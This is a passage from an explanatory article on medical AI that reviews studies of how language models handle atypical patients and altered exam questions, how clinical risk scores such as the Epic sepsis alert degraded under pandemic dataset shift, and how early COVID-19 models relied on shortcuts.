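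About a year after the first results, the best score had risen from 52% to 75% on the same 100 questions. This is good evidence against treating the original failure as a permanent limit of LLMs. The comparison with people is weaker. The human figures match the earlier ones exactly, so they appear to come from the same five physicians. Their average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 75%, so a sizeable gap in either direction is still possible despite the finding of "no significant difference". The physicians also had only two hours for the 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, which is a short time for questions designed to mislead people who answer quickly.

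Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most physicians missed. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11, consistently wrong on five and neither on four. The researchers take this as evidence that strong models can avoid fixation where people are most prone to it. But selecting questions that most physicians missed guaranteed a low physician score, which was 36%. A fair comparison would also include the physicians' results on the questions the model missed.

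The questions have also been public since early 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Shidara and colleagues do not report checking for this. The score could still reflect a real improvement, but results on new questions of the same kind would be more convincing.

### Pairs of nearly identical patients

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result in the same month. Its test has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a copy with one decisive fact altered, which changes the correct diagnosis.

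In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and a relative once had a collapsed lung. In the ordinary case, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the other case, his history instead includes a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. A model makes the error this pair tests for if it answers "collapsed lung" both times.

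The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients, each with a list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities. Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the true diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5% in probability. An LLM turned the data into a patient's account, found the phrase that best separated the two diseases, and replaced it with a fact typical of the rival disease. Three other LLMs judged the result, and the original and altered accounts went into the test as a pair if at least two accepted the new diagnosis. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%.

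The study uses three measures:

- *Baseline accuracy* is the share of ordinary cases that the model gets right.
- *Robust accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gets both cases right.
- *Bias trap rate* counts only pairs whose ordinary case the model got right, and gives the share in which it repeats the old diagnosis for the twin.

For GPT-5 the three figures are 54.3%, 15.8% and 51.9%. So out of 100 pairs, it gets about 54 of the ordinary cases right. Of the twins of those 54 cases, it gives about 28 the old diagnosis (51.9% of 54), gets 16 right, and gives the other 10 a different wrong diagnosis. The table shows this calculation, rounded, for GPT-5 and five of the other models.

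| Model | Ordinary cases right, per 100 | Twin: old diagnosis | Twin: right | Twin: another error | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 43.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 30 | 7 | 8 | 66.1% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 36.7% |

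Chen and colleagues also looked at the models' written reasoning. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the decisive fact was missing from the reasoning. In most of the rest, the fact appeared but had too little effect on the answer, and in others it was explained away. These proportions are approximate because GPT-5 classified the errors itself and human experts checked only a subset. They still suggest that it would be useful for a doctor to check a model's explanation for the one fact that doesn't fit, and to be suspicious if it is missing.

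### Why the two results differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as physicians on mARC. On MedEinst, however, when it had diagnosed the ordinary case correctly, it wrongly repeated that diagnosis for the case's twin 60.9% of the time. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings, but the tests are so different that they probably explain most of the gap.

One difference between mARC and MedEinst is the form of their questions. mARC is multiple choice, and some of its clues are conclusive, such as the missing brain. MedEinst asks the model to name a disease, and most of its clues only make a diagnosis more or less likely. A past clot makes a clot in the lung much more likely, but it does not exclude a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of one. In a real emergency department, doctors would keep both possibilities open until they saw this patient's scan. The MedEinst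 paper's worked example nevertheless treats the past clot as ruling out a collapsed lung.

The low baseline accuracy is another warning sign. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5 answered 96.3% of questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2%. On MedEinst's baseline cases, both scored about 54%. Chen and colleagues define these cases as typical, but their filter kept only those in which two diagnoses were nearly tied, and nobody would expect a doctor or a model to get such cases right reliably. The odd wording probably also lowers accuracy. In the paper's sample case, the patient describes the pain as "heartbreaking" and rates its speed of onset 9 out of 10.

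An LLM also wrote the altered facts, so they may contain errors that a clinician would not make. The three LLM judges were GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which then took the test. This overlap could help them, because the test contains only twins that at least two of them accepted. But they were told to judge whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, not whether the old one had become wrong. Some twins may therefore have two defensible answers, and a model that gives the old diagnosis counts as trapped.

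The physicians' review partly answers this objection. They judged whether the diagnoses were appropriate and logically consistent with the changed fact, and they passed nearly all the pairs in their sample. But they reviewed finished pairs and did not diagnose the cases themselves, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5's score of 16 pairs in 100.

Both results can be true. The best models of 2025 could usually reason correctly from an outright contradiction, at least in a short puzzle. They often gave too little weight to a single changed fact in a long list of symptoms, although the size of that problem is uncertain. An atypical patient in a clinic is more like the long list, so MedEinst is more relevant to these patients, although mARC's results are more trustworthy.

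### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

Chen and colleagues go further and claim that more capable models are more susceptible, which they summarize as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They propose that a large model learns the usual patterns so well that it filters out evidence against them.

Chen and colleagues' own results support this only weakly. Across the 15 LLMs they tested without an added agent framework, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate works out to about 0.49. It falls to about 0.26 without the two smallest medical models, which solved few ordinary cases. Baichuan-M2-32B, a mid-sized medical model, has the highest trap rate. Within the Qwen3 family, the trap rate falls from 54.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version to about 43% for the two larger ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that size and robustness are not meaningfully correlated.

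The trap rate can also make a weak model look good. Lingshu-7B had the lowest rate, 36.7%, but it gave the right answer for only about 21% of the twins whose ordinary case it had solved. Many of its wrong answers were spread across other diseases. GPT-5 got about 29% of its twins right, and no other LLM tested on its own solved both cases in more pairs. When choosing a system for a clinic, how often it is right matters more than which wrong answer it gives.

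Evidence from outside MedEinst also points the other way. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 LLMs on questions about reasoning, cognitive bias and awareness of their own limits. The larger models did better but still had clear weaknesses.

Chen's team also built an agent to address the problem. It lists the patient's facts before settling on a diagnosis, then looks for evidence that separates the candidates. If a finding expected for a disease is absent, the agent counts that against the disease. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, baseline accuracy rose from 40% to 69%, and the trap rate fell from 43% to 34%. Part of this gain came from practice, since the agent could draw on 853 training cases made by the same method, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. Without that practice, baseline accuracy was 55% and the trap rate was 38%. The more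 careful procedure seems to help, but even the full system solved only 24% of the pairs.

### Changing the answers instead of the patient

A simpler way to look for pattern matching is to change the answer options but keep the patient's case the same. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". In one question, a newborn has a foot that turns inward, a condition that usually corrects itself, and the original answer was reassurance. The researchers used the 68 altered questions for which a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct.

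| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table, whose arithmetic is consistent. The paper's text assigns the drops of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, and *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) repeats the text's version.

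Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model which truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. Someone answering the original question only has to find the best option, but to choose "none of the other answers" they have to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, and in medicine the second-best step is often defensible. The clinician did not confirm the new answer for 32 of the 100 questions. Students would probably lose marks on the altered questions too, but no people took the test, so the size of the drop is unknown.

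The differences between models are more informative than the drops themselves, because all six faced the same harder task. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. This fits the improvement on mARC. The figures are imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and Bedi told Dolan that the study does not fully show what AI can do.

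### Adding details that do not matter

A model can also fail by changing its answer too readily. For *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and added ten irrelevant sentences to each. In one case, a man has kidney failure and purplish, mottled feet two weeks after a heart procedure released cholesterol fragments into his blood vessels. The added sentences mention his fishing boat, his tax clients and the granite countertops in his new kitchen.

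Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, and attributed it to silica from the countertops. Silica dust is linked to scleroderma in people who work with stone, but choosing a countertop does not involve that kind of exposure. The much larger gpt-oss-120b noted that the kitchen was irrelevant and got the diagnosis right.

Across all the cases, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop among the nine models. gpt-oss-120b lost 1.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1, neither a statistically significant change. For Llama, five irrelevant sentences did as much harm as ten. Replacing the ten sentences with blank space did no harm, so the drop came from their content, not the extra length. Scattering the sentences through the case, as patients tend to do with irrelevant details, did more harm than gathering them in one block.

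This experiment complements MedEinst because developers could lower a model's trap rate by training it to react strongly to any unusual detail, but irrelevant details might then change its diagnoses too. A good test of how models handle atypical patients would include both small details that should change the diagnosis and striking ones that should not. It would also use real patients whose final diagnosis is known and test doctors under the same conditions as the models. None of these studies does all of this.

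The newest models tested in these studies date from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. The studies did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Because mARC scores rose so much in a year, it is unclear whether the newer models would fall for the same traps. Running mARC on them would be cheap, but its questions have been public for well over a year, so a high score would be hard to interpret without a fresh set.

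## When a pandemic changes the patients a model was built on

An atypical patient is one odd case among many ordinary ones. In the spring of 2020, the whole mix of hospital patients changed within weeks. Hospitals postponed planned operations, many people with other illnesses stayed away, and patients with a new virus arrived. The risk scores already running in those hospitals came from the records of earlier patients. Clinicians were not yet using LLMs, so the evidence is about scores that predict dangers such as sepsis and death. (Models that researchers built for COVID-19 itself had a different problem, a lack of past cases.)

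### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the information a model receives about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results, and y the outcome it predicts, such as death. P(x) is how common each combination of measurements is, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given measurements. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) describes dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution, P(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), a shift must involve a change in P(x), P(y|x) or both.

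In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients, P(x), changes, but the risk for any given kind of patient, P(y|x), doesn't. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports a change in the mix at a Munich university hospital. In the first wave of COVID-19, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of surgical cases, and the median age rose from 56 to 58. A perfect model would stay accurate under covariate shift, but real models are approximations and tend to be least accurate for the kinds of patients that were scarce in their training data.

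In *prior shift*, the share of patients with the outcome, P(y), changes, but patients with and without it each still look like their earlier counterparts. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed more than 5 million US veterans a year. The share who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 3.9% in the winter of 2018–19 to 3.0% two years later. A model that still reflects the old rate will overstate most people's risk. Some of the inputs changed as well, so this isn't a pure case of prior shift.

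In *concept drift*, the probability of an outcome given the same inputs, P(y|x), changes. Before 2020, fever and fast breathing in a hospital patient often pointed to bacterial sepsis. After COVID-19 arrived, the virus often caused the same signs. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes this as a shift in the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

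### What a rise in alerts can mean

If 5 in every 100 patients have sepsis, the earlier sepsis alert, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, fires for 4 of those 5 and for 9.5 of the other 95. The table compares this case with two changes a pandemic might bring.

| Situation | Alerts per 100 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 13.5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
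| Specificity falls to 75% | about 28 | 4 | about 24 | 14% |
| Sepsis becomes twice as common | 17 | 8 | 9 | 47% |

Nurses would get more alerts if the model's specificity fell or if sepsis became more common. A fall in specificity means the model has got worse, whereas more sepsis makes each alert more likely to be right. A count of alerts can't distinguish the two, so somebody has to check how many of the patients really have sepsis.

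Sepsis can also become twice as common because patients without it have left. If 50 of them go home, 5 of the remaining 50 patients have sepsis, and the alert fires for 8.5 of the 50. The share of patients who trigger an alert rises from 13.5% to 17%, but nurses receive fewer alerts.

The example is slightly oversimplified because it keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed as the disease becomes more common. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, a study of emergency patients with suspected COVID-19, notes that sensitivity typically falls and specificity rises when prevalence is lower. In an epidemic, sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall, so a real surge of sepsis might also bring a higher rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis.

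### The sepsis alerts of 2020

The usual example of a model failing in the pandemic is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used score from the medical-records company Epic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts, at most one per patient per day, in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The study aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case.

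Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. Patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The increase was fairly widespread among the larger hospitals, but the smaller ones varied. The University of Michigan, one of the four systems, paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had said there were too many.

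Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts don't show whether the model had got worse or the patients had got sicker. They point out that cancelled operations could explain the higher share of patients with alerts, since people waiting for planned surgery are fairly healthy. But the absence of these patients explains at most 5 percentage points of the 11-point increase. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must come from sicker patients, more false alerts or both.

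Sicker patients are a plausible cause, because more than a quarter of the people hospitalised in the first wave moved to intensive care or died. Even an accurate alert might have been of little use. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. The pause was defensible whether or not the model was still accurate, so it doesn't prove that accuracy had fallen.

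The model also had serious problems before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a Michigan study of nearly 30,000 patients. The patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, although the article attributes the missed cases to dataset shift caused by the pandemic.

### Surgical deaths in Munich

Andonov and colleagues measured how accurately models could predict, from information available before an operation, which patients would die in hospital. They used a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They trained both on patients from June 2014 to March 2020 and then tested them on each later phase of the pandemic.

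They report two measures of how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. *AUROC* is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. *AUPR* summarises, across all alert thresholds, what share of warnings are correct and what share of deaths the model catches. Guessing scores roughly the death rate, which was about 0.01 here. When deaths are this rare, AUPR is more sensitive than AUROC to a rise in false warnings. The table gives the results for XGBoost, including a second version whose training data also covered the first wave.

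| Period | Original model, AUROC | Original model, AUPR | Retrained model, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.144 | – |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.074 | – |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.052 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.136 |

The original model's AUPR roughly halved in the first wave, then recovered without any changes to the model. At the threshold the researchers chose, the share of warnings followed by a death fell from 8.6% to 6.7%, though the model still flagged about three-quarters of the patients who died. However, only 22 patients died after surgery in the first wave, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.96, which includes the pre-pandemic value.

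The same group later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024). They trained 269 models on data from 2014 to 2019 and tested them on patients from just before and during the first wave. Average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. The models that did best before the pandemic mostly relied on different inputs from those that did best during it, which the researchers take as a sign of concept drift as well as covariate shift.

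This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because all 269 were tested on the same 2,251 first-wave patients, of whom 22 died. The very low p-values therefore show that the models declined together, but not that another hospital would have seen the same decline. The models also scored unusually well in the comparison period, January to March 2020, when their average AUPR was 0.22, compared with 0.12 on the validation data from 2014 to 2019. Measured from 0.12, the fall is about 40% instead of 69%. Some decline still seems likely, because the strongest models, which combined several others, scored 0.27 and 0.26 on the two earlier sets and only 0.09 in the first wave.

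### Hospitals where the scores held up

Some hospitals saw no decline in model performance. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models that predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier patients and compared AUROC year by year up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, and the researchers report no surge of alerts during the pandemic.

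The researchers, several of whom work for Dedalus, a health-software company, reported yearly averages, which could hide a few bad weeks in April 2020. They also judged the predictions at the end of each patient's stay, when the record was fullest. At one of the hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it came from the growing number of observations in each record. The staff's experience of the alerts could therefore change even while the AUROC stayed stable.

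*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a real-time test, at an Amsterdam hospital, of a model that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria. Doctors did not see the predictions. Between October 2021 and September 2022, 328 of the 3,035 emergency visits involved COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of the original tests. This is good evidence that a model can tolerate some patients with a new disease, but COVID-19 visits were only about a tenth of the total, and the test began more than a year after the first shock of the pandemic had passed.

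Gradual change can also make a model less accurate, without a pandemic. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The sepsis model's AUROC had fallen by 0.09 by 2017–2019, while predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator worsened less. Guo and colleagues illustrate the sepsis result with 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model would miss 4 of the 11 in 2008–2010 and 5 in 2017–2019, and its false alarms would rise from 25 to 32.

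The Boston hospital may not be typical. An earlier review, *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021), found 12 studies that had checked whether models got worse over time at ranking patients by risk. Only three reported a decline, and all three used data from this hospital. By contrast, all 11 studies that checked calibration reported that it got worse.

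### Detecting a shift

The most direct check is to compare predictions with what happened to the patients, but this takes days for a blood culture result, two weeks for a score that predicts death within two weeks, and 90 days for the veterans' score. The Epic alerts had risen by 43% three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, so a hospital relying on 90-day outcomes would have learned about the problem months late.

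Monitoring the inputs avoids the wait. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated this with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their system works in four steps:

1. It runs the patients from a reference period through a trained model and stores the pattern of outputs.
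2. Each day, it does the same for patients from the latest 14 days.
3. A statistical test estimates how likely a difference this large would be by chance.
4. If the difference is too large to be a plausible accident, the system reports a shift.

The method can detect shifts without knowing which patients died. It found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, but it did find one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, which would not have made the news, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with lung disease. The method detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test.

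A system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs can flag harmless changes and miss concept drift. If feverish patients look the same in their records but now have a virus instead of a bacterial infection, the inputs and outputs may hardly change, so someone still has to check a sample of the patients.

The veterans' score shows why counting alerts can also fail. It ranks people by percentile, and several offices of the veterans' health service treat the top 10% as high-risk, so the number of high-risk veterans can't surge, whatever happens to the patients. AUROC stayed stable between 2016 and 2020, but the share of high-risk veterans who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate 18,288 additional false positives.

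Something besides the pandemic probably contributed to the decline, although Kolla and colleagues associate it mainly with the pandemic. The share had already dropped from about 18% for the scores of December 2018 to 15.7% for those of December 2019, roughly two-thirds of the total fall from 2018 to 2020. The 90 days that followed December 2019 ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect most American hospitals.

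Where outcomes are known quickly, staff can monitor a model's accuracy directly. Schinkel and colleagues did this with *control charts*, which factories use to detect faults. They plotted the model's accuracy (AUROC) each month and calculated limits from its normal variation. No month fell outside the limits, although AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. With about 250 patients a month, a chart like this would detect a collapse in accuracy but could easily miss a moderate decline.

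### Recalibrating

The simplest fix is to adjust the model's probabilities without changing the rest of the model. In logistic regression, developers replace z, the weighted sum of a patient's measurements, with a + bz and choose a and b to fit recent outcomes. Changing only a raises or lowers everyone's risk together, which suits a pure prior shift, where only the frequency of the outcome has changed.

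Among the veterans, the outcome rate fell from 3.9% to 3.0%. The odds therefore fell from 0.0406 to 0.0309, so the developers would multiply each patient's odds by 0.76. A patient with a 20% risk has odds of 0.25, which would become 0.19, or a risk of 16%.

Recalibrating needs relatively few outcomes because it estimates only one or two numbers. Even so, 22 deaths in two months, as in Munich, are few enough that the true death rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. In the 2021 review by Guo and colleagues, all the recalibration methods improved calibration, but they often didn't improve the model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The usual methods keep patients in the same order of risk, so they can't help the veterans' score, because the same people would remain in the top 10%.

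### Retraining

Retraining recalculates the model's weights from newer records, so it can in principle correct concept drift. But it needs far more outcomes than recalibration, and the new patients may not be typical for long. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibrating for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the growth of telephone and video appointments, but nobody knows early in a shock which kind of shift it is.

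Andonov and colleagues warn against retraining too soon. In the summer of 2020, an XGBoost model retrained with first-wave patients scored an AUPR of only 0.052, compared with 0.150 for the version that wasn't retrained. By the second wave, the two versions scored about the same.

The warning is sensible, but their results don't show that the first-wave patients caused the harm. They made up only about 2% of the new training data. The researchers had also chosen new technical settings, and the retrained XGBoost model used 275 inputs instead of 587. The retrained neural network was already much worse on held-out patients from its own training period, with an AUPR of 0.080 against 0.187 for the original on the equivalent test. Chance and the new settings may account for much of the difference. Andonov and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions side by side for a while, which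 would help whatever the cause.

Subasri and colleagues got a more favourable result in Toronto. When they updated their model each time the monitor detected a shift, its performance during the pandemic improved significantly. The model predicts death within two weeks, so new outcomes arrive fairly quickly, and seven hospitals supply more outcomes than a single hospital would. But the study simulated these updates using old records. A hospital in the middle of a first wave would also have needed staff free to check the updated model before using it.

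### Training for robustness

Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to prevent the decline with three simple precautions that used only data from before the pandemic: giving older records less weight, training on only the latest six months, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. None worked. The first two failures aren't surprising, because records from late 2019 contain no more information about a lockdown than records from 2015.

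Guo and colleagues tested more elaborate methods in Boston. Most of them treat each period as a separate environment and push the model towards patterns that hold in all of them. Another gives extra weight to whichever period has the largest errors. Some also used up to 1,500 recent patients whose outcomes the researchers withheld to imitate the early weeks of a shock. Overall, these methods did no better than ordinary training on the same years. Among the 100 example patients, ordinary retraining on data up to 2016 missed 3 cases of sepsis and raised 29 false alarms, while one of the robust methods missed 3 and raised 28.

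Training on more varied data looks more promising. Subasri and colleagues found that training on data from all seven hospitals together raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both teaching and community hospitals. However, this helps with differences between hospitals, and none of the seven, all in one city, would have had COVID-19 patients to train on in 2019.

### Who has to keep watch

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a device after it goes on sale, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024). The hospital is usually the first to see its patients change, so the manufacturer depends on it for data. In the United States, the FDA lets a manufacturer describe future updates in its original application and then make them without applying again. This could cover routine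 recalibration, but it is difficult to specify in advance the changes that an unforeseen shock would require.

Kolla and colleagues want regulators to go further, with regular audits of risk scores, modelled on the FDA's monitoring of drugs, and limits on how much the scores' performance may drift. Neither is currently required. Some rules also discourage quick repairs. Schinkel and colleagues note that ethics and certification guidelines often require a model to stay fixed while researchers evaluate it.

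Hospitals can act sooner than regulators or manufacturers. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend a committee that includes people who understand both the AI system and its clinical use, and that works with the developer to keep checking the system. Michigan had such a committee in 2020, and it switched off the sepsis alerts within four weeks based on nurses' complaints, well before anyone could have collected enough outcomes to retrain the model.

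## Diseases and disasters with no precedent in the data

The Epic sepsis alert was developed before the pandemic, and in 2020 hospitals used it on a new patient population. The pandemic also created tasks that no existing tool could do, such as detecting COVID-19 on a chest X-ray and identifying drugs to treat it. Researchers had to build new systems with very little data on the disease or draw on existing knowledge of other diseases.

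### Interpolation, extrapolation and transfer

*Interpolation* means estimating a case that lies between known ones. Suppose a patient takes phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. On 250 mg a day her blood contains 4 mg per litre, and on 300 mg it contains 6. A straight line between these points predicts 5 mg per litre on 275 mg a day, which is close to the true level of about 4.9.

*Extrapolation* means estimating a case outside the known range. If her doctor extends the same line to 450 mg a day, it predicts 12 mg per litre, which is within the usual target range of 10 to 20. The true level would be 36, which is toxic. The body clears phenytoin with an enzyme of limited capacity, so the level climbs steeply as the dose approaches that limit:

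level = K × dose / (V − dose)

For this patient, V is 500 mg a day and K is 4 mg per litre. A pharmacist who knows the formula can work out both constants from the two original measurements and predict the dangerous level correctly. So extrapolation can be more than guesswork, but it usually requires knowing what causes the pattern in the data.

*Transfer* means applying what is known about one kind of case to a related kind. In January 2020, a Berlin laboratory designed a working test for the new coronavirus without a sample of it, using its published genetic sequence and its similarity to the virus that causes SARS. But the comparison with SARS was misleading about how to contain the disease, because people with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms, while SARS patients mostly did so after becoming clearly ill.

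### X-ray readers and risk scores for COVID-19

By 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, researchers had described 66 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting who would become seriously ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) screened 4,909 titles to find them and recommended none of the models for use.

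Several of these models had excellent scores but were built on very small samples. One used 18 pieces of information to detect COVID-19 pneumonia, but only 26 of the 132 patients in its training data had the condition. With so few cases, its score may largely reflect chance patterns. Another model, for severe illness in children, had a perfect score, but its developers tested it on the same 105 children they had used to build it, only eight of whom were severely ill.

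The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues covers studies up to February 2021. They screened 126,978 titles and found 606 new models, or tests of existing models, for predicting the course of COVID-19. They rated 29 of these at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk, most often because the sample was too small. Five models, including QCovid and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, performed adequately in the sounder studies. So researchers could build usable scores for a new disease, but they needed data from many more patients than anyone had in the first weeks.

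A high risk of bias makes a model's reported accuracy unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. The problem also affected models that don't use AI. COVID-PRECISE's *Living Review* notes that all types of models were prone to bias, from pen-and-paper scores to software that reads medical images.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed COVID-19 models based on chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020. Only 61 passed screening for relevance and quality, and none of those offered a model of potential clinical use. Many papers failed screening because they didn't explain how the researchers had chosen or trained the final model, which left hospitals with no good way to tell whether those models worked.

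Some of the remaining studies used children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19. A classifier trained on the images from such a study could score very well just by distinguishing children from adults. In another study, the supposedly independent test images included the images used for training.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether classifiers were relying on *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Following a common approach in the recent literature, they took 408 COVID-19 images from scientific articles and websites, and more than 112,000 images without COVID-19 from one American hospital. A classifier could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the label.

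The classifier did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half its performance on images from Spain. To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of the important parts of each image, which often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Swapping these letters between images with and without COVID-19 changed the predicted odds of disease much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which mimicked a difference in how patients were positioned, raised the predicted odds.

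The classifiers had learned some real signs of COVID-19, including cloudy areas in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. They also warn that testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. For example, if men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both the original hospital and the new one, a classifier that recognised a patient's sex could score above chance at both.

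Better data can remove some of these problems. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-19 images from one of these three, a Spanish collection, in a second experiment, but took the images without COVID-19 from a separate collection. Their classifiers still did badly on images from elsewhere, so even carefully collected images can create shortcuts when researchers combine them with others.

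### A drug from the existing literature

The best-known success of AI in the pandemic came from transfer. BenevolentAI, a London company, had built a *knowledge graph*, a database of links between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. Software had extracted many of the links from scientific papers. The company's scientists used it to look for an existing drug that might treat the new disease, and published their suggestion in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020. The search combined the work of people and software:

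1. The scientists decided to look for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering lung cells. With the graph's help, they settled on AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside, as a target.
2. The graph listed 378 substances that block AAK1. Doctors could already prescribe 47 of them, and six of those blocked it strongly.
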